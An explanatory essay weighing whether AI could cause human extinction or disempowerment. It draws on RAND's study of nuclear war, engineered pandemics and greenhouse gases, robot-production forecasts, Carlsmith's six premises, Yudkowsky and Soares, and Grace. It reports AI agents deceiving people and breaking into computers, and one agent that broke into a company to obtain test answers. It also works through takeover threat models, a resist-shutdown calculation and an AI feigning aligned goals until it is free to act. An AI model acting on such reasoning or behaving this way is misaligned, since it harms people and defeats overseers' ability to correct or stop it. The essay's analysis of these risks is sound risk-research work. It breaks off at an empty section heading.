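For his 2023 post, Lee asked a security expert to name the most important cyberattacks that had disrupted physical equipment. The expert named three from the previous 15 years. A program that attacked Iran's nuclear facilities slowed uranium enrichment. An attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut off power to about 200,000 people, and a 2021 attack on the billing system of an American fuel pipeline led its operator to stop deliveries for several days. Lee thought such attacks would remain a nuisance even if AI made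 them 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging. But workers in Ukraine restored power within hours by bypassing the computers, which works only where equipment still has manual controls and someone there knows how to use them.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by 2026 language models were operating robot arms, flying drones and programming robot dogs. The range of machines that software can command limits this route. Lichtenberg reports that Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, joked at a business conference that the company's café needs a barista because it had yet to find a coffee maker that software could operate.

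Firms are already handing over authority to AI, usually in small amounts. The Next Web mentions an agent in Australia that removed a person from a gym's waiting list because the gym's software allowed it. Petersson expects AI to run whole companies eventually, and guesses that a business like Walmart is about two years from replacing all its people. But he sells this kind of experiment, and his own shop in San Francisco still relies on people to step in when Luna goes wrong.

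Armies already use many drones, but people have so far made most of the decisions. The war in Ukraine pushed production of first-person-view drones above two million a year, but a pilot usually flies each one using video from its camera. Lee considers autonomous weapons one of the most plausible existential risks from AI because their control systems could malfunction or be hacked. Commanders can withdraw authority they have delegated to these weapons if they notice a problem in time and the weapons still respond to them.

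An AI without a body can still have physical effects, but it is slower, easier to notice, and needs human help for many things. Sienicki and Sienicki warn, though, that evidence for one step towards extinction does not support the whole path, and an agent that can hire a barista is still very far from being able to operate without people.

### The people who keep the computers running

Lee's stronger objection is that even if the AI tricked a laboratory into making a virus that killed everyone, its data centres would still need people. Large staffs constantly fix faults in the electricity supply and the internet, though both seem automatic to customers. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, Lee writes, the internet would "quickly grind to a halt", and so would any AI that relied on it.

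To survive its own attack, an AI would need *self-sufficiency*, the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and machines going without human labour. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, count survival without human maintainers among four requirements for an AI to cause extinction. It involves at least five kinds of work:

| Link | What people do now | What would happen if they stopped |
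|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supply fuel, run power stations, repair lines | Computers would shut down once local supplies ran out |
| Data centres and networks | Replace servers, maintain cooling, mend cables | Capacity would shrink as parts failed |
| Chips | Run chip factories and make their tools and chemicals | Worn-out chips would have no replacements |
| Materials and transport | Mine, refine, load and drive | Repairs would end when stores of parts ran out |
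| Robots | Build, program and repair them | Machines doing the other four jobs would break down in turn |

People do an enormous amount of physical work. In the United States alone, 8.8 million people work in production, 6.2 million in construction and extraction, and 6 million in installation, maintenance and repair, according to Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI*. The AI boom itself depends on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and cooling technicians, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

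Chips are probably the hardest part of the supply chain to run without human workers. A single chip factory costs billions of dollars, and its tools come from other factories that need specialised tools of their own. Knowing how to make something is little use without the layers of industry needed to produce it. Lee illustrates this with a modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years, who would starve or be killed by Neanderthals long before making a gun.

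But an AI wouldn't need every link at once. If 5% of its chips failed each year (an invented rate) and it could replace none of them, 60% would still work after ten years and 8% after fifty. With humanity gone, the AI could also take over the computers that people had been using. An AI that could keep the power and cooling going at a few well-stocked sites might therefore have years to learn to make chips. Keeping those sites running would be much easier than running the whole world economy, but it would still take robots that can mend a power line or replace a pump without human help.

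### Robots in 2026

Few existing robots can do anything like that. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots of each kind factories made in 2025 and how long annual production has been taking to double:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
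| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The number of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most of them can't do much useful work. Buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Four-legged robots are used commercially for inspection and security, but mostly to look at things rather than repair them.

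Robotic arms have done precise factory work for decades, as long as engineers programmed every movement in advance. Newer systems that learn from recordings of people operating robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder thinks controlling the machines has always been the main obstacle. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material, and later to perform surgery, so machines with a competent operator can do skilled physical work. If AI becomes a competent operator, much of the mechanical problem is already solved.

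People who run factories tend to be more cautious. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in June 2025 that robots could do perhaps 10% of the company's operations, or 20% with humanoids, but not 80% (Fortune (2025)). His example was a worker in Germany who used a bicycle tyre and a wheel with a wooden slat to close the tailgate of a truck that had got stuck on the production line. Power stations and data centres also develop faults that nobody planned for, and an AI that had killed all the mechanics would lack this kind of improvisation.

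Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Another commentary in Fortune (2026) cites claims that truck drivers would be obsolete as soon as 2019. *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains*, a Steel for Fuel blog post about the crews who repair power lines, gives one reason for slow progress. By the age of 21, a person has had 184,000 hours of practice with their hands, counting time asleep. Language models need thousands of times more words than a child hears, and if robot hands need extra practice in the same proportion, they will need billions of hours.

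That is a serious obstacle for a small fleet but not for a large one, if robots can pool what they learn. Running nonstop, the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would take about seven years to log a billion hours between them, while a million robots would take six weeks. Robots' manual skills could therefore improve slowly for years, then sharply faster once robots became useful enough to sell in large numbers.

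### From a million robots to a billion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the case for very fast industrial growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In their account, AI first raises output by directing human workers. Robot factories then build more robot factories, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. They estimate that with today's physical technology, such factories could copy themselves about once a year.

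Binder reaches a similar figure from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Building many more factories now would achieve little, because nobody would be free to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put far more of its output into growth. Binder calculates that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The calculation requires no new inventions except AI that can do the mental work of any human employee, and Binder doesn't think current systems are close to that.

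A simple example shows how much depends on the doubling time. It is only an illustration, because nobody has a million robots that can do general physical work. Suppose that someone did, and that the number in working order doubled every *d* years. After *t* years there would be

robots = 1,000,000 × 2^(t/d)

| Doubling time | Robots after 10 years | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.02 billion | 10 years |
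| 2 years | 32 million | 20 years |
| 3 years | 10 million | 30 years |

If the number of robots doubled every year, one million would become about a billion within a decade, or one for every eight people. If it doubled every three years, there would be only 10 million after a decade, about half the number of Americans who now work in production, construction and repair, and reaching a billion would take about 30 years. Denain and Rivière find an average doubling time of three years for current robot production. Their figure measures annual output rather than robots in use, and most of that output is vacuum cleaners and drones, so it is at best a rough guide to how fast capable robots would spread.

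The figure of a billion robots is just a round number and doesn't mark the point at which AI could do without people. If each robot did one person's job, a million robots would need to double between four and five times to match the 21 million Americans in those three kinds of work. That would take a little over four years at the fast rate and thirteen at the slow one. The world has many more such workers, but an economy with no people to house and feed would need fewer of them.

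The first million humanoid robots may be the slowest to build. Each joint of a humanoid needs a *reducer*, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière calculate that the entire world supply of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. These estimates assume that ordinary human managers and workers do the building, and don't account for robots that build robots.

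Growth this fast has happened before. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes multiplied by 2.8 each year. But the economy was mobilised for war and could convert its car factories, and the growth stopped when the war ended.

Electricity is another bottleneck because power stations are expensive and slow to build. Binder estimates that even in an investment boom, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. The boom might also draw more people into factories at first, so AI could become more dependent on human workers before becoming less so.

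An economy can be almost fully automated and grow extremely fast while still being unable to survive without people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. An AI that had killed those workers would have nobody to do the remaining task. If power stations or chip factories could not run without that task, the rest of the automated economy would eventually stop as well.

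### What an AI's dependence rules out

A far-sighted AI that wants to keep operating has a strong reason not to kill everyone while it still depends on human workers. It could wait until robots were able to do the work, or it could keep the workers it needed. In either case it would not have to leave people in charge, and those it kept alive for their labour could be permanently disempowered. This reason to spare people would disappear once the AI no longer needed them, though it might have others.

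Lee expects the wait to last for decades, which would give people plenty of time to change course. On the evidence from 2026, decades are plausible but far from certain. If AI learns to control robots well, the doubling times in the example suggest the change could take as little as ten or fifteen years. People would also need a reason to use that time. Robots that stock shelves and repair power lines would cause less alarm than a secret robot army, because they would arrive as products and each buyer would have a good reason to want more. Lee concedes in the comments that humanity may lack the foresight to avoid putting AI in charge of important infrastructure. He proposes keeping critical machines off the internet and under the control of people on site.

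An AI's dependence on human workers offers no protection if the AI doesn't plan that far ahead. If its task ends this week, a power failure next month won't affect that task. An AI might also misjudge how much it relies on people, especially if most of the economy around it looked automated. In either case, Lee would be right that the AI would soon stop running, but only after everyone had died.

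AI's dependence on human workers offers even less protection against human attackers. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible could use AI to help design or deliver a weapon, and would not care whether the data centres kept working afterwards. It would need a working weapon and enough help to use it, but not a robot workforce or a self-sufficient AI.

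## Whether any weapon or hazard could kill everyone

It is not obvious that any weapon could kill everyone, whether people or an AI used it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, investigated this with an engineer and a mathematician, and they published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon) in May 2025. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all.

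The team then tried to prove itself wrong by working out how an AI might exploit three dangers that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. The AI would succeed only if the whole species died, so a collapse of society did not count. The team asked whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI would want to make one.

The hypothesis is easy to defend because it includes the word "conclusively". An attack might well work even though nobody can show in advance that it would, so failing to refute the hypothesis would not show that people are safe. But those who argue that extinction is possible also need to support their claim. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill the survivors, who live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

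### Nuclear war

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or one could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory notes in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that RAND treated deception and unauthorised control as serious risks.

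Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries hold. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

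Most of the deaths would come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years. This is called *nuclear winter*. Models of climate, crops and fisheries give the following estimates:

| War | Warheads used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year 2 |
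|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, with strikes on several other countries | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The models use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. In the largest war, four in five people are left without food, and at least a billion survive. The models assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. They leave out hardier crops and foods that need little light, which would save lives. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase the death toll.

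The figures also cover too short a period. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the cold would begin within weeks, affect both hemispheres and be at its worst two to three years after the war. In the models, it lasts about a decade, and more people would die in that time. But even in the worst years of the largest war, crops would yield about a tenth of their normal calories, and Australia and New Zealand would do much better than most countries.

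Scientists have argued about nuclear winter since the 1980s. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that the whole planet would cool if a great deal of soot rose high enough, but they disagree about whether it would rise that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons expect much less. Ross thinks the interests of these institutions have shaped their scientists' judgement. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

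The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the question. Its committee reviewed existing research without running its own models, and it was not asked to cover fallout. It found uncertainties at every step, and these accumulate. For example, a blast can put out flames or leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire, and fires in past wars may not show how modern cities, built from different materials, would burn.

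This dispute could change the death toll by billions, but it matters less for extinction, because fewer people would starve if the weapons laboratories are right. RAND's conclusion is in doubt only if the famine models are too optimistic. They may be, since the largest war in the table uses only about a third of the warheads that RAND assumed. But tripling the warheads might not triple the harm, because the National Academies note that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. They also note that a country at war would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

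CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture that atmospheric scientist Brian Toon gave in October 2026, describes estimates of the dead that range "from none to Earth's population". It suggests that fallout would kill only a tenth as many people as the explosions, but that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions, a toll approaching the population of the planet. Such a toll can still leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

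Damage to the ozone layer would add very little to the death toll of a nuclear war. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts the extra deaths from ultraviolet light at more than 75,000 in some cases, far fewer than explosions and famine would cause. For the largest war, it estimates that skin-cancer deaths over a century would fall by about 17,000, or by about 1,100 after accounting for people already killed by famine.

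On this evidence, a nuclear war fought with today's weapons would be a global catastrophe but probably would not cause human extinction. However, the size of the arsenals is a policy choice. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and an economy in which robots build factories could make many more if whoever ran it wanted them. RAND's finding applies to current arsenals and would need rechecking if they grew.

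### Engineered pandemics

RAND's team was less reassuring about disease, judging that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly 100% of the people infected, and that an AI could help it spread worldwide quickly. The main obstacle to killing everyone is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The attacker would then have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means. RAND could not determine whether human extinction by this route is likely, but did not rule it out.

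Isolation has protected people before. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept infected ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. But a community can only shut out a danger it has noticed, and it then has to feed itself for as long as the danger lasts.

The 1918 pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, the epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, who had never been exposed to these diseases. Even those epidemics left survivors, but natural diseases are a weak guide to engineered ones, whose properties people can choose.

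Specialists disagree about how likely an engineered disease is to kill everyone. Some biosecurity researchers have called the chance extremely low but have not ruled it out. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over a century, but existential catastrophe includes outcomes with survivors. Several diseases together, or a disease combined with another disaster, seem more likely to cause extinction than a single disease.

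RAND expects that an AI dependent on today's infrastructure would shut down while the isolated communities were still alive. To reach them, the AI would need human helpers or large numbers of generally capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could hire people or convince them to help. That might work at the start of an attack, but it is hard to imagine anyone still helping it at the end.

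### Potent greenhouse gases

RAND believes ordinary global warming does not threaten extinction, because people would move to wherever remained habitable, even the poles. Other assessments also put the direct risk of extinction very low, although some researchers say it is dangerous that the worst cases remain unexplored. In one climate model, for example, very high carbon dioxide levels break up the low clouds that help cool the planet, which adds another 8 °C of warming.

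Some gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. Each year, people produce more plastic than that and emit roughly a hundred times as much carbon dioxide.

This case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. RAND called it "a true extinction threat", but found it unclear what AI would contribute, since people with enough factories could do the same thing without it. Unlike with bombs or disease, living far from other people is no protection if nowhere is habitable, so the attacker would not have to look for survivors.

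The attacker would, however, have to keep an enormous industrial project secret or prevent anyone from stopping it. If the total were 300 million tonnes, producing it over ten years would mean making 30 million tonnes a year. In 2018, scientists used air samples to detect illegal production of a gas that damages the ozone layer, even though emissions were only around ten thousand tonnes a year. Production three thousand times larger would also need factories, workers, raw materials and permits. Timothy B. Lee's argument that people would notice a secret robot army applies here too.

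Independent climate research mostly concerns carbon dioxide, so it doesn't test RAND's figure for these other gases. The figure may well be right, but much less evidence supports it than supports the famine estimates.

### What an AI would need

RAND's analysis of the three cases produced a list of four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

1. The objective of killing everyone.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
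3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. He also finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

No AI system in 2026 is known to be close to that. Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots "aren't plotting to end the world". AI agents have deceived people and broken into companies' computers, so they meet a few of the list's requirements for persuasion and control. They meet almost none of those for survival, because robots that could maintain power stations and chip factories barely exist.

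RAND includes survival without people among the four capabilities an AI would need because the killing would have to continue after society had begun to collapse, not because an AI might care about its own future. This makes sense for nuclear weapons and disease, which would leave survivors in remote places. It makes less sense for greenhouse gases, which would go on heating the planet for centuries without anyone's involvement. RAND's list of minimum capabilities for the gas case, as The Sociable gives it, includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction, but not survival without people. An AI might still need to survive long enough to stop people from countering the heating. But the claim that every route needs all four capabilities looks too strong, and RAND's claim that none of these disasters could happen by accident is also open to dispute.

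Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also help against human attackers, so they would be useful even to people who doubt that AI will ever be able to kill everyone.

### How few people could start again

Whether a war or a pandemic ends the species depends partly on how small a population can recover. Vermeer puts the minimum at a few thousand people.

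That fits a rule of thumb from conservation biology. A population needs an *effective size* of about 50 to avoid the worst effects of inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. Effective size is usually smaller than the headcount, because some individuals have no offspring and others have many. In wild animals it is often only about a tenth of the headcount. If the same were true of the survivors, an effective size of 500 would require 5,000 people, which was also the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction.

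Much smaller groups have lasted for generations. Fewer than thirty people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesians with them, settled Pitcairn Island in 1790. By 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants. But they had fertile land and a mild climate, which survivors of a nuclear winter would not have.

After the first few years, the growth rate matters more than the starting number. If a population starts at *N* and grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it will be

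population = N × (1 + g)^t

A population of 4,000 growing by 1% a year would reach 8 billion in about 1,460 years. If it shrank by 1% a year instead, it would die out in a little over 800. These calculations leave out bad luck, which matters a great deal for a small group. A single failed harvest or epidemic could wipe out a village of 100 people that had been growing steadily.

If a disaster killed 99.99% of people but left warehouses and farms intact, the survivors would have food stocks meant for a population ten thousand times larger. They could live on these while they learned to farm by traditional methods. Fallout would kill some survivors, but probably not all, and it probably would not reduce births enough to threaten extinction.

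RAND nevertheless warns that the risk of extinction could remain high even if the surviving population is viable, because that population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". A few thousand people who could otherwise have repopulated the Earth might all die in an eruption or a cold decade that would not wipe out a population of eight billion.

### One blow or several

It would be hard for a single disaster to kill everyone, because some people live too far away, have their own food or happen to be in the right place. A second disaster might kill those survivors. RAND accepts that a capable attacker would realistically combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. For example, a pathogen would not need to stay more than 99% lethal if a different weapon struck the survivors.

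Five catastrophes that each killed 99% of the people still alive would reduce 8.2 billion people to fewer than one. But this calculation assumes that surviving one catastrophe has nothing to do with surviving the next, which is often false. A remote island that grows its own food is a good place to be in a pandemic, a nuclear war or a collapse of world trade, so the same islanders might survive all three.

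An attacker that looked for survivors would change this, because it could aim each new attack at whoever was left. An early attack could also weaken the people it did not kill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water and power systems and raise food prices far from any explosion, because these systems are closely linked and have little spare capacity. Governments would be overwhelmed when people needed them most. A pandemic that health services could otherwise have contained might then spread unchecked.

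Even combined, these disasters would have to be extraordinarily thorough to kill everyone. Someone would also have to continue the attack while the society that supplied the weapons, fuel and information collapsed. Human attackers would face the same hunger and disease as their victims, but an AI with its own power supply and robots could keep searching for survivors for years. Such an AI would therefore be much more dangerous than a human group with the same weapons, and dispersal would offer less protection against it than against any disaster in history.

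### Hazards that nobody has identified

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three known hazards. In its view, RAND's team was trying to predict how something much smarter than itself would think and act. The Observatory's other main objection, that an AI would probably take control first and could kill people later, doesn't depend on which weapons exist.

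The list of hazards is certainly incomplete. In 2024, a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research to create *mirror bacteria*, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They warned that these bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. RAND's pandemic case doesn't fit this hazard well, because the bacteria could spread through the environment, so avoiding other people might not be enough. Human scientists identified this hazard without AI, and a much more capable AI system would probably find others.

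People can sometimes put a limit on a danger without fully understanding it. Some have worried that experiments in particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without destroying it, which is good evidence that the experiments are safe. Similarly, the long survival of humans and their close ancestors suggests that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. No such record exists for things nobody has made. Evolution has produced an immense number of organisms, but mirror bacteria are not known to be among them.

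None of this is evidence that a weapon capable of killing everyone is possible. Some readers of the Observatory's reply were unconvinced for this reason. One wanted a concrete example. Another argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious way to answer RAND would be to describe one strategy that works. They have a point, because a more intelligent designer will find more of what is physically possible but can't make an impossible weapon possible. Vermeer mentions people who are nearly certain that a superintelligence would use some novel technology, such as nanotechnology, to wipe out humanity. To justify that confidence, they need an argument about the technology itself, not only about the designer's intelligence.

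But if the claim is that a superintelligence would find something people have missed, we would expect people to be unable to name it whether the claim is true or false. The lack of an example is therefore weak evidence either way. Extinction by an unknown weapon is conceivable, but it isn't plausible in the sense of having a known mechanism, and we shouldn't treat it as either established or excluded.

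If RAND's calculation about greenhouse gases is correct, people already know of one way to make the Earth uninhabitable, so the case that extinction is physically possible does not depend on unknown weapons. An AI would need no new science to use this method, but it would need to control a large part of the world's chemical industry for long enough that nobody could stop it.

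## How people could lose control of an AI

An AI could take control by killing or frightening a small part of humanity, and would then have as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone else. RAND's study counted an attack as successful only if it killed the whole species. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the country they want to rule.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about one in 7,800, and the country surrendered. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, too few deaths to count as a global catastrophe.

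That figure leaves out the German army. Its troops had invaded four days earlier and were fighting inside Rotterdam, so the Dutch surrendered to soldiers who could occupy the country as well as to the bombers. Britain, where no German army had landed, did not surrender, although eight months of bombing from September 1940 killed more than 40,000 civilians, at least six times the Dutch share. An AI that could only do damage from a distance would be more like the bombers over London. To rule, it would need soldiers, police and officials, whether human or mechanical. The occupiers of the Netherlands relied heavily on Dutch civil servants and police who stayed in their jobs.

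The example is too comforting in another way. Allied armies eventually freed the Netherlands, but nobody outside humanity could free humanity from an AI. Rotterdam makes it plausible that an attacker could take control while killing few people, but Germany already had the means to occupy and govern. How an AI could get into that position needs a separate argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out such an argument about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

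Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, made their own estimates.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
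| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

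Carlsmith's total was therefore about 5%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Companies now sell agents that make and carry out plans, which leaves little doubt about premise 2 and reduces the doubt about premise 1. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping his other figures gives a total of about 10%.

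Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the exact numbers. With his low and high guesses for each premise, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%. He also worries that splitting an argument into more steps can bias the product downward, because people hesitate to call any one step nearly certain. He regards the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

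The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their combined estimate for the whole argument was 1%. (Multiplying the figures in their column gives only 0.2%, because the product of the average answers need not equal the average of each person's total.) They mostly accepted that people would build such systems and find them hard to make safe, but they doubted that the damage would escalate so far. Several objections to Carlsmith's argument are also about whether it would.

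Carlsmith's argument ends in permanent disempowerment, not extinction. He mentions extinction as one way an AI might remove people from power, but he thinks it could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people value. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe his scenarios as "ultimately leading to human extinction", but his premises don't include extinction. To estimate the probability of extinction, we would need to multiply his 5.4% for disempowerment by the chance that AI systems taking power would kill everyone in the process or afterwards. If that chance were one half, an invented figure, the result would be 2.7%.

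Premise 4 relies on an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, including money, computing power and not being shut down. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task. If it cooperates, people will shut it down before it finishes with probability *s*. If it tries to disable the off switch, the attempt fails with probability *f*, and failure means certain shutdown. Its chances of finishing are

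cooperating: 1 − s

resisting: 1 − f

So resisting is the better choice whenever *f* is smaller than *s*, even for an agent that doesn't hate people or fear death. By the same comparison, a weak agent with bad goals would behave well, because an attempt to resist would almost certainly fail. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system might cooperate long after its release and stop only once circumstances had changed in its favour. But the calculation assumes that the agent values nothing except its task and that it considers resisting at all.

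### What Yudkowsky and Soares add

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In Carlsmith's terms, they treat premises 3 to 5 as close to certain once someone has built a superintelligence, and they add that disempowerment would lead to everyone's death. They don't say that anyone will build one, and they call for an international effort to prevent it.

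AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) relays the book's argument that, because training only adjusts a model until its behaviour looks right, it may leave the model with goals that merely happened to produce good behaviour during training. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food and so gave them a taste for sweetness. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise discover, once it had more power, that it could win more approval by drugging people than by helping them.

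Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few of the goals training could give an AI would leave room for human wellbeing. The AI could harm people without being hostile to them. Most people wish orangutans no harm, yet people destroy the forests where orangutans live for the land.

Carlsmith is more cautious about such analogies. He points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many parts of the process that produces an AI. The sucralose example shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but not how often this happens or how often the wrong goal would be deadly.

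The book also argues that people would lose the conflict that followed, even against an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to Stockfish, a chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player without knowing which moves it will make. But chess starts with equal forces. A person with enough extra pieces can beat the best program, and humanity would start with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations. The comparison is more convincing if people have already put the AI in charge of many of these.

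Reviewers have complained that the book's evidence doesn't justify its certainty. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by a reviewer who agrees with about half of the book, says that it relies on two important unstated premises and proves less than it claims. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables where readers would expect evidence, and that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. A story can show that a takeover is conceivable, and a good one can make it plausible, but near-certainty requires a reason to think that almost every other scenario ends the same way.

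### An AI need not seek power

Grace (2022) challenges premises 3 and 4 in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. A system that always chose whatever best served a single goal would often have a reason to acquire every resource that might help. But no physical system can do the calculations this requires, so real systems only approximate it, and to very different degrees. The range runs from a thermostat to a machine that would influence a whole culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

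Useful AI might be far from pursuing a goal by every possible means. Grace imagines a system that makes plans and forecasts to keep Walmart profitable but never tries to manipulate everyone's brains, because it behaves like someone running a shop. People buying AI might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who find surprising ways to advance the company.

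In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which most customers wanted systems like the text and image generators of the time, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. That future has become less likely, because companies have since sold agents that do try. Many of these agents still fit her broader picture. Luna, an agent that ran a shop, showed no sign of pursuing profit at any cost. OpenAI's agents fit less well, because they broke into another company to get the answers to a test.

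Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's goals would be disastrous, because people's values differ too and most people could live with a future shaped by someone else's. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs almost never does. If AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors might be harmless.

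She names an important exception. A system that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended goals until it was free to act on its own, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. An image generator can't do this, because people want only the face it draws. With an agent, people also care about what it will do later, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of that if the agent can recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which arranges the evidence under claims close to Carlsmith's, therefore treats this awareness as a precondition. It defines the awareness as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use.

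### Misbehaviour so far

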